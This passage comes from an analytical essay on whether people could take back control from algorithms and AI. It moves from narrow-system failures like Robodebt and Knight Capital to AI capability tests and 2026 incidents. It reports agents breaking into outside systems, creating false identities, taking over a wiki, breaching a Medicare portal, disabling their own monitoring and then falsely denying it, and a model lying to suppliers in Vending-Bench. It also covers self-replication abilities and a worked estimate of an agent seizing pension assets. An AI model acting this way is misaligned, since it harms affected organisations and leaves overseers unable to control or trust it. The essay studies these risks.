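The companies could switch off their algorithms at any time. The 2020 experiment suggests that people would then spend less time on their platforms, and the companies would presumably lose some advertising income. Individual users on X can choose the chronological feed, although this doesn't undo the changes to the list of accounts they follow.

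### Why some stopped in minutes and others took years

| Case | What the software decided | Who could have stopped it | How long it ran | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | How fast to sell futures contracts | The fund or the exchange | About 20 minutes, with a five-second pause | More automatic halts |
| Knight Capital | How many orders to send, and where | Knight | 45 minutes | A fine, an outside review and a merger |
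| Robodebt | Who owed money, and how much | Ministers or the department | About four and a half years | A settlement, and a requirement for better proof |
| RealPage | What rent to recommend | RealPage, its customers or a court | At least seven years, including three after its exposure | The same kind of software with older data |
| Social media feeds | Which posts each person sees | The company, or each user for their own feed | Still running | Some platforms offer a chronological feed |

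The sophistication of the software doesn't explain these differences. Robodebt was the simplest of the five, and it lasted about 50,000 times as long as Knight's router.

A better explanation is who paid for the mistakes. Knight was losing $10 million of its own money a minute, so the people who could stop the router urgently wanted to. Robodebt brought in money for the government, and RealPage's software was supposed to do the same for landlords. The costs fell on welfare recipients and renters, who couldn't turn the systems off themselves and had to persuade a court to act.

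How easily people can see the damage also matters. Everyone in the market could watch prices collapse on 6 May 2010, and Knight's staff saw the unwanted positions growing even though they couldn't explain them. But a false debt notice looks the same as a correct one until somebody finds the old payslips, and tenants can't easily tell when their rent is $50 too high.

Knight could clearly revoke the router's control over its trades, since the firm was more than willing to accept the consequences of stopping it. Robodebt is harder to classify. The government could have ended it, and the consequences would have been bearable: once a court forced it to act, the scheme was gone within months and benefits continued. Ministers kept the scheme going for four years because they supported what it was doing or did not want to admit that it was wrong.

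The Australian government kept control of Robodebt throughout. Ministers used a crude program to do something they wanted to do, and they had no trouble dropping it when they finally chose to. But control is always relative to somebody, and it is reasonable to conclude that the people Robodebt billed had almost none. To a person with a false debt, it made little difference whether the program or a minister was in charge.

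If the allegations are true, RealPage fits the same pattern. The landlords kept their buildings and could set their own rents, but renters lost the protection of competition, which had never depended on any landlord's goodwill.

Social media feeds come closest to the handover of control that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. The algorithm optimizes a proxy, competition for users' time discourages any one company from giving it up, and the effects on opinion can persist after the setting that caused them is changed. But the evidence shows only modest shifts in attitudes, and it doesn't show that companies have tried to remove their algorithms and failed.

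No institution in the five cases turned against its software and then found that it could not manage without it. This is some evidence against the claim that narrow algorithms have already become irrevocable, but these programs were fairly easy to do without. Australia had paid benefits for decades before Robodebt, and landlords had set rents before RealPage existed. A program that had replaced the only people who knew how to do the work would be a harder test.

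The five cases also share some conditions, so they amount to fewer than five independent tests. Both trading failures happened on US markets, where trades pass through a small number of exchanges with a legal duty to keep order, so together they count as only slightly more than one test. Robodebt and the RealPage dispute happened in countries with independent courts and newspapers willing to pursue the story. Without those, both systems might have continued unchanged for much longer.

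### The failures nobody noticed

These cases are well documented because they drew attention. Robodebt took an average of about A$2,000 from each person who paid, enough for some to go to a tribunal. If the same faulty rule had taken A$20 from each of the 381,000 people, the total would still have been A$7.6 million, but hardly anyone would have taken a day off work to object.

The effect of X's algorithm was even less visible. A user whose priorities shift slightly over seven weeks can't know what they would have thought with a different feed. Researchers could detect the change only by comparing thousands of people randomly assigned to different feeds. Most narrow systems, including those that process insurance claims or job applications, never go through a published test like that.

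The sample of five cases also leaves out programs that worked well for years, which would make narrow algorithms look safer, and failures that companies fixed quietly, which would make them look less safe. It is hard to say how many of those failures there are.

In October 2011, ten months before the disaster, Knight forgot to remove test data after a weekend drill, and one of its trading desks used the data to generate prices when the market opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed how that one system worked and added a line to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The SEC described the episode in one paragraph of an order it issued because of the much larger loss that followed.

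## What today's general-purpose AI takes and what it is given

Leading AI models can now do many kinds of work, unlike the programs behind Robodebt and the flash crash, which could each do only one job. In one week of December 2025, people used Anthropic's assistant Claude for software, science, health and their relationships, according to the usage data in *Who's in Charge?* Claude models have also run a shop and broken into computer systems. Asking only whether a narrow optimiser or a superintelligence could take control therefore leaves out the systems that companies actually use, which are far broader than any trading program but don't outperform the best people in nearly every field.

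Today's general-purpose AI models also have uneven abilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls these abilities "jagged" compared with people's. How much control of resources a model could take, and how much people should give it, depends on which of its abilities are strong.

### Copying itself and running a shop

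Some tests measure directly whether a model could get money and computing power. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), splits self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, copying out the model's own weights (the numbers that make up the model), running the copy on other computers, and staying there for a long time. The team built 86 tasks in 20 families and tested five models on them.

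The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task families when it had ten attempts at each task, and on nine families in their hardest versions. The models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass the identity checks companies run on new customers and to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

Ten attempts is a generous allowance. If the attempts are independent, a model with only about a 7 percent chance on each has an even chance of succeeding at least once. A real bank might close the account after the second failure. An escaped copy would also need all four abilities together, and if it had a 50 percent chance at each, it would succeed about 6 percent of the time.

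*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson of the start-up Andon Labs, tests whether a model can hold on to money as well as earn it. Each model started with $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run, and had to find suppliers, order stock and set prices over months of simulated time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But every model failed in some runs. A model might misread a delivery date, try to sell goods that hadn't arrived, and never recover.

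Andon Labs later extended the test to a simulated year and told the models to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, averaged about $8,000. The previous best, Gemini 3 Pro, had averaged about $5,500, and Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000. Opus 4.6 also lied to suppliers and promised a customer a refund, then decided not to pay it. Its instructions encouraged this, so it is weak evidence about how the model behaves in ordinary work. But it shows that a general-purpose model can find dishonest ways to increase a bank balance without special training in fraud.

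Real customers were harder to deal with. For *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, while people did the physical work. The model sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and lost money. Newer models with better tools later stopped most of the losses.

All these results are old by the standards of the field. The model that scored highest on RepliBench and lost money on metal cubes could do software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. Public models can now do tasks that would take that person more than 20 times as long.

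### Longer tasks, weaker judgement

That comparison uses METR's time horizon, which measures how difficult a task a model can do. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50 percent chance of success. It doesn't measure how long the model can work unattended, and models usually finish several times faster than people.

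METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, at 320 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It found that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which would increase it tenfold each year. From 2019 to early 2025, it had doubled about every seven months.

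If the current pace continued, public models would reach a time horizon of 160 hours, roughly a working month, in a little over nine months. A month is about how long the pension fund's agent would have to hold the assets in the test suggested earlier. But time horizons are measured with nobody working against the model, and the model fails half of its attempts at tasks of that length.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could really be as short as 12 or as long as 62. The trend would also be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its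 strongest people, because those tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks from the November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are improving, though, and METR rated the newest ones "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

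The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the charts badly overstate what models can do at work (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, 2026). Using a separate index of AI capability, he estimated that the best models should have had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent reliability by September 2026. Data on the work that OpenAI's own staff gave its models implied a horizon 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes. The figure for Google was about 9 minutes. When he compared the same models, the gap shrank to a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

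Part of the gap comes from how each side measures time. METR's testers don't know the project, so a job that takes them an hour might take an insider ten minutes. Staff may also give a model tasks that nobody could do. But these reasons probably don't fully explain a 33-fold gap.

The weakness matters for seizing resources because much of that work has no right answer to check against. An agent that wanted to keep a pension fund would have to judge which trustee was suspicious and whether to act before the audit. It might be much better at finding flaws in the bank's software than at judging when to use them.

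### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents went beyond the intended limits of tests and affected real people and organisations. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Anthropic published several of its own. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) objects that the word "rogue" treats software as a person and hides the real issues. It is more useful to ask what the agents ended up with.

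Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, all built by the same partner. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the real internet. Access to computers is a resource, but the models had reason to think that these computers weren't real, and nothing suggests that they tried to hold on to them after the tests.

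AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. According to Moody, agents in that test created false human identities to try to manipulate people. The false identities were a means of finishing the exercise, and the model mostly overstepped its limits without gaining anything lasting.

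A group of OpenAI agents came closer to occupying a resource when they took over an old German-language wiki. For some time they used it as a message board to work on tasks together, sometimes posing as its administrator. Moody says that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public. A page on an old wiki is worth very little, but the case is relevant to Karnofsky's scenario, which depends on AI systems coordinating with each other.

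In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The agent entered the portal without permission, but it didn't take control of Medicare's money or records.

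Two later cases involved the agents' own supervision. In October, OpenAI said that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied doing so. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company thought this could be "benign" persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The agents gained no money or computers, but they did gain some freedom from oversight. A strategic agent would seek that early on, although an agent trying only to finish its task might also weaken monitoring.

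Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government agencies' sites. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company says that Claude usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, a smaller model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site, which marked it as spam.

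| Incident | What the agents gained | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in four misconfigured tests | Access to outside computers | Gained, apparently not kept |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | False identities for use in the exercise | Mostly overstepped |
| OpenAI agents on the wiki | A shared message board | Gained and used for some time |
| OpenAI agent and Medicare | Entry to a data portal | Gained access, no control of the system |
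| OpenAI agents and monitoring | Less supervision | Gained until OpenAI found out |
| Claude on public websites | Nothing of lasting value | Only overstepped |

Estimates of how often agents do this vary enormously. Anthropic found three of its four break-ins in a search of about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in transcripts that search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Four in 481 million is one in 120 million, whereas nine in 43 is about one in five. In many of the transcripts in the larger sample, the model had no internet access and so couldn't have broken into anything. In the smaller sample, a very capable model had a hard task, an open connection and no cyber safeguards. The higher rate is probably a better guide to what a model might do with a real opportunity, but it comes from one kind of task.

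None of the agents had to defend what it gained against people determined to take it back, so the incidents provide little evidence about whether a seizure could last. They do show that broad, imperfect models will sometimes take access they don't have permission to use, without any sign of a long-term plan. In response to the incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

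### Low risk, for a reason that may not last

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was unlikely. According to the report, the models probably lack strong covert capabilities (the ability to do harm unnoticed) and are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment across most situations. If some misalignment does exist, monitoring and other safeguards are likely to stop it from causing a catastrophe. Even so, Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

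METR checked the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low for the models that existed in July, but mainly because those models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

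The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and METR didn't change its conclusions.

A model that is safe because it can't do much becomes less safe as it improves, unless something else improves too. The limits of a model's abilities are also hard to find. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's June release and still couldn't find an upper bound. The model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

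Better behaviour in tests would be somewhat reassuring, but Cotra warns that companies may have trained their models to do well on those tests. She says there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control.

### What people hand over in conversation

People gave AI systems nearly all the power these systems have today. Some of those people are individual users asking for advice. *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, uses 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025.

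They graded each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, value judgements or actions, with "severe" as the highest level. A conversation would be severe if the assistant confirmed a delusion or the user outsourced decisions across many parts of life. It would be mild if the user asked whether now was a good time to send a message.

AI models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. A small model first removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger model rated the rest. On a sample that people had also rated, the larger model's rating was within one level of the human rating over 95 percent of the time. The small model kept almost 90 percent of the moderate and severe cases, so the published rates may be slightly low.

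The potential for severe reality distortion was the most common serious problem, appearing in 0.076 percent of conversations. *Who's in Charge?* calculates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with this potential. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred. In 0.048 percent of conversations, or about 720 in 1.5 million, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some of them had acted on it. In another 0.018 percent, or about 270, users had done something that didn't fit their own values. Some people sent messages the assistant had written for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true numbers are probably higher, because a user who regrets taking advice may never come back to say so.

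The share of conversations with at least moderate potential to disempower the user varied by subject, from about 8 percent for relationships and lifestyle to roughly 5 percent for health and under 1 percent for software. In one pattern, the assistant wrote users' romantic messages word for word over 50 to 100 exchanges and told them how many hours to wait before replying.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower them got more approval than average. Training an assistant to maximise approval could therefore make the problem worse, which is the kind of proxy failure that Christiano describes. The study also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to judge whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, and the model sometimes rated the more disempowering answer higher.

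An assistant that scripts someone's love life doesn't gain any money, and the person can stop using it. But people who approve of advice that weakens their judgement will find it hard to notice when they should take a decision back. Software made up about 40 percent of the conversations and is where companies have given AI the most work, but the study reveals little about it because writing code rarely involves the user's personal values.

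### Who writes the code

*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave investors that figure for its code contributions in an October 2026 filing. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. Anthropic has a reason to advertise Claude's productivity because it is selling shares, but the change is too large to be explained by that.

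So much code is difficult to review carefully. If an engineer used to contribute 100 lines a day, forty-five times that is 4,500 lines, or more than nine a minute over an eight-hour day. Nobody can understand code at that speed, so the engineer must rely on automated tests, other AI reviewers, or a quick look at the parts that seem important.

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overstate or understate Claude's share.

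Google DeepMind's figures look more modest. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company saw no significant speed-up in its overall AI progress.

These numbers conflict less than they seem to, and both could be true of the same company. Anthropic's 90 percent is about who writes the code, while Google DeepMind's 88 percent is about whether a person was involved. A change that an engineer describes in two sentences and the model writes entirely would count towards both, and the engineer would still have decided what the software should do. Anthropic's 26 percent is more relevant to control because whoever leads a project chooses what to try next, and its rapid rise matters more than its level.

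Outsiders have only partly been able to check how this affects the pace of research. METR had access to a lot of private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Newsroom America summarises the finding as a possible doubling of the speed of AI progress at the company. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

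AI companies are an unusual sample. They are probably the organisations most likely to delegate work to AI faster than they can supervise it, because their staff understand the models, get them first, and are making products that are easy to test.

### Banks and ministries

Banks seem to have given AI much less independence, at least until recently. For *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed firms and found that three-quarters already used AI. Of the uses they reported, 55 percent involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. Nearly half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because another company had built it.

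The survey predates current agents, so the 2 percent figure has probably risen. The lack of understanding may matter more, because it makes a human reviewer's approval of a loan less meaningful.

The most striking government appointment of an AI so far may have given it less power than it appeared to. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a "minister" responsible for public procurement, the awarding of state contracts to companies. He said this would help to end corruption. But a president's decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Diella had the title, but the people who chose its instructions and data could keep the power. At the pension fund, by contrast, the trustees kept their titles after their AI assistant had started making the decisions.

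### The argument over handing over decisions

In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about how much decision-making people should hand over to AI. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI.

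Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, both argued for keeping people in charge. Neither named Anthropic. Their companies compete with it, so the argument also served their commercial interests, though that doesn't make it wrong.

Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will (Newsweek, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

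The two sides are closer than the headlines make them seem, since none of the three executives publicly argued that AI should rule. The harder disagreement is about where completing tasks ends and governing begins. A car that chooses its own route is clearly completing a task. So is a program that decides one benefits claim, but a government could give it a million more claims without deciding to let AI govern.

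## Whether people could take control back

A government that had let a program decide a million benefits claims might later want to give that work back to caseworkers. A narrow optimiser would not resist, because it has no model of the officials who could remove it and so can't deceive them or copy itself elsewhere. But a program can stay in control without resisting. People may depend on its output or have lost the skills to replace it, it may work too fast for them to intervene, or some of them may profit from it.

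Each of these could make it impossible for people to take control back, or could only require a sacrifice. If nobody is willing to make that sacrifice, control is irrevocable for now, but the sacrifice required could become smaller or people could change their minds.

### Dependence and speed

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, people could safely switch an AI off only if they noticed the danger in time, could reach every component involved, and wouldn't create a greater hazard by stopping it. The last condition is doubtful if people have come to depend on the AI.

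If the benefits agency switched its program off with nothing to replace it, a million households would lose their payments. But if the agency has even an old copy of the payment list stored on a separate system, it can pay everyone on the list while it hires caseworkers. The only extra cost is paying the 20,000 households that the program would have suspended. At $1,000 each, that comes to $20 million a month, or about 2 percent of the total.

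Dependence on AI could stop people from taking control back if many essential services relied on each other. Repair crews need phones, phone networks need electricity, and power stations need repair crews. If AI ran all three and nobody knew how to restart one without the others, people might run out of food before they got the services working again. In less extreme cases, people could still take control back, but they would have to endure disruption.

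Speed mostly affects how much damage a program does before anyone stops it. Before people can act, they usually have to detect the problem, understand it and decide what to do, and a fast program may have finished by then. Automatic limits can act before anyone understands the problem, as the exchange's five-second pause did in the flash crash. If an agency's faulty program pays out $1 million a minute and staff take 30 minutes to stop it, the agency loses $30 million. A rule that halts payments after $5 million would prevent most of that loss.

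*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a harder case, in which people who try to oversee commerce find only that it moves faster than they can understand. A spending limit is little help to people who can't tell good transactions from bad ones. They could still pass laws to slow commerce down, but their economy would produce less and might lose business to countries without such laws.

### How fast lost skills return

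There is little direct evidence that experts lose skills by working with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study that tested whether doctors did worse without AI after getting used to it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland carried out without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it to help find growths that can become cancerous. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of examinations in the three months before the introduction and 22.4 percent in the three months after.

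The fall is worrying, but the study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of it. Even if AI caused all of it, the doctors' detection rate was still nearly four-fifths of what it had been.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, argue that a much larger loss would be almost permanent. In their model, a person's skill *H* runs from 0 to 1. Once the AI is gone, skill returns at the rate

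d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)

Here α is the speed of learning, and ε, set at 0.01, is a small capacity to learn from nothing through education or training. People with little skill learn slowly because they have little to build on. Park and colleagues conclude that recovery from near zero is "prohibitively slow" and takes time on the order of 1/(αε).

Their equation implies a faster recovery than 1/(αε) does, because learning speeds up as skill returns. Suppose a half-skilled pension analyst needs two years to reach 90 percent of full skill. Under the equation, someone starting with no skill would reach that level in just over six years, whereas 1/(αε) would be 92 years. If ε were a hundred times smaller, perhaps because hardly anyone was left to teach, it would still take only about ten years.

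In the model, dependence lasts longer if the AI stays available, because people who are worse than the AI keep delegating and never practice. Employers could change that by requiring people to do some tasks without AI. In the simulations, requiring this for 20 percent of tasks left people with almost twice as much skill as they had without the rule.

Lost skills therefore look recoverable, though six years is long enough to discourage most governments. Losing skills may also make people less inclined to take control back. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) uses the term "preference inversion" for people who prefer to keep delegating, can no longer do the work themselves, and deny or play down what they have lost. A trustee who knows what the fund gave up and still thinks the program is worth it doesn't fit this description. The paper offers a theory and doesn't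 measure how many people are in this state, but trustees who were in it would be unlikely to try to rebuild a human team.

### People who profit from the program

A narrow program's owners and employees can resist in ways that the program can't, by anticipating threats, hiring lawyers, lobbying ministers and advertising. The general intelligence used to defend the program may therefore come from these people.

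In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of AI entrepreneurs, their employees, and the service and infrastructure companies whose income depends on AI's expansion. Its members would have money, political power and a shared interest in making everyone else more dependent on AI.

People who benefit only a little from a handover could also keep it going. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) models users who weigh the quality of a result against the effort it takes. Delegating benefits them at first because it saves so much effort. Later, undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to check the work, so everyone may end up worse off.

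For example, a clerk might spend ten hours producing a report worth 100 points, or 10 points an hour. With AI, the clerk spends one hour on a report worth 90. Even if errors eventually cut the report's value to 50, the clerk still gets 50 points an hour and has no individual reason to stop using AI. The office might prefer the old reports, especially if other departments rely on them.

People who benefit from a system can stop everyone else from taking back control for a long time. Ministers defended Robodebt for years, although the program was only a simple rule. But this obstacle disappears if the people who benefit change their minds, lose an election or lose in court.

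### Unable to stop, or failing to stop

Critch and Krueger's test for prepotent AI is whether people could stop a system if they all suddenly agreed to. That assumed agreement removes obstacles such as lobbying and companies' fear that their rivals might keep delegating to AI. Lost skills, physical dependence on AI and any resistance from the system would remain.

| What people have handed over | If everyone agreed to take it back | If people disagreed as they do now |
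|---|---|---|
| One benefits program | The agency could replace it within months | The result depends on who runs the agency |
| Narrow programs throughout the economy, coordinated by people | Output would fall for years while people relearned the work | Those who went first would lose business, so it might never happen |
| Connected services that maintain themselves and handle new problems | People might not be able to keep food and power flowing without them | Rival groups would probably protect the services they relied on |
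| Armed forces run by a strategic agent | People might lose, because the agent would resist | The agent could also side with one group against another |

If people handed control to narrow systems, the most plausible result would therefore be a decline that they could stop at any point but don't. Critch and Krueger thought this possibility "may be a very important consideration for humanity". They set it aside partly because they suspected prepotent AI would make the Earth unsurvivable by default, so the intermediate category would matter little. That reason doesn't apply to narrow systems, which mostly aren't prepotent.

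The test is whether people could stop or reverse the system's effects, but in some cases those effects last after the machines stop. For example, if narrow programs had emptied a region's underground water to maximise crop sales, everyone could agree to turn off the pumps, but the water might take centuries to return.

People could stop a decline if they all agreed, but this is also only slightly reassuring. They rarely all agree on anything expensive, and a disaster they could have prevented can hurt them just as much as one they couldn't. But as long as people are able to stop a system, a treaty, a court order or a new government could still work, whereas they would have needed to act earlier against a system that nobody can stop.

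### The case for correction

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that people can deal with slow problems as they appear. A sudden AI takeover may not be obvious until it is too late to stop, and a powerful opponent will be trying to make it succeed. A gradual handover would give people years to study what was going wrong, and AI that was only mildly misaligned could help them fix it. In the extreme case, everyone would be losing power and so would have a strong reason to act. He concludes that much of the work on the problem can wait.

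He also argues that handing decisions to AI is not necessarily bad. People can be selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might increase their effective control of events. If so, leaving those decisions with AI would be sensible.

Critch and Krueger mention the ban on CFCs as an encouraging precedent. In 1973, scientists discovered that these chemicals, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer. Fourteen years later, countries agreed to ban them in the Montreal Protocol. CFCs were probably easier to give up than AI would be, because manufacturers could switch to substitutes.

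Whether a 14-year response would be fast enough depends on when people recognise the problem. In the earlier growth model, delegating firms start with 1 percent of all capital and grow at 30 percent a year. If people recognised the problem at the start and took 14 years to respond, those firms would hold about 17 percent of capital by then. If people recognised it only when the firms held 10 percent, the share would reach 69 percent before they responded.

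Jedlička criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out any human response, which he thinks treats people as onlookers. Technological change has often provoked organised resistance. The Luddites attacked textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection from AI.

He adds that the workers AI displaces are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so a handover might go much further in one than in another. If enough people expect AI to take over, that expectation could lead them to prevent it. He calls an upheaval caused by anticipating very advanced AI a "social singularity".

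This seems a fair criticism of any forecast in which nobody fights back, but it is a weaker reason to expect resistance to succeed. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect on the machines, and Jedlička acknowledges that suppressing an uprising can strengthen the existing order, delaying change for decades or permanently setting a society's path. He also warns against survivorship bias, since societies that escaped earlier technological traps may not escape this one.

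### How the means of correction could weaken together

*Gradual Disempowerment* predates both criticisms but contains a partial reply. People normally use one part of society to correct another, as when voters regulate companies or public opinion restrains governments. But the same connections can spread harm. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

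Trying to fix a problem in one part of society can also create one in another. For example, if a state replaces lost wages with an income for everyone, its citizens come to depend on it. Regulating AI's influence on culture would give officials more power over what people read and hear. Giving voters more power over officials would help, unless AI was already shaping what voters believed.

Suppose consumers, courts and elections each have a 30 percent chance of failing to correct a harmful handover. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent. If a single cause would make all three fail together, the chance is 30 percent. Chin and colleagues similarly argue that humanity's resilience has historically relied on having many parts that don't fail for the same reasons.

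Davidson's argument depends on governments being able to notice slow problems. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes how they could lose that ability. Each crisis pulls analysts away from long-term work, until rebuilding their teams costs more than any government will spend. In the paper's simulations, the damage becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with some common safeguards. These figures are weak evidence because the process they are supposed to demonstrate is built into the simulations.

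Davidson also describes how people might ignore the warnings. In his strongest argument for the opposing view, most people choose AI that plays down the danger and dismiss careful studies showing that it misleads them. Those who take the danger seriously use less AI and start fewer AI companies, so they control a shrinking share of the economy.

The reply is strongest on force. Revolt has been people's last resort against governments, and *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that advanced AI will anticipate unrest and suppress it before it has any effect. If this worked, the resistance Jedlička expects would lose much of its strength. But suppressing unrest this way would take more than facial-recognition cameras. As long as people command and staff the police and the army, they can refuse orders, so a handover to narrow systems would leave this check weaker but in place.

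### A handover can prepare a seizure

In the cases so far, the AI has not been trying to keep control. A later system that does seek control will have less to do if people have already handed over resources. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, AI systems are more likely to gather what they need to disempower people if they already have crucial roles in the economy. The AI systems in Karnofsky's scenario had to find a secure base of property and servers, but after a large enough handover, they might already be running one.

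The pension fund shows how large the effect could be. In the earlier example, its agent had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing the assets, partly because it had only a 50 percent chance of getting an opportunity and a 10 percent chance of beating the response. After ten years of handover, the agent holds every password and the analysts have retired. Suppose an opportunity is now certain and the chance of beating the response is 50 percent, while the figures for its ability and its tendency to try stay the same:

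0.5 × 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5 percent

The risk is ten times higher, although nothing about the agent has changed.

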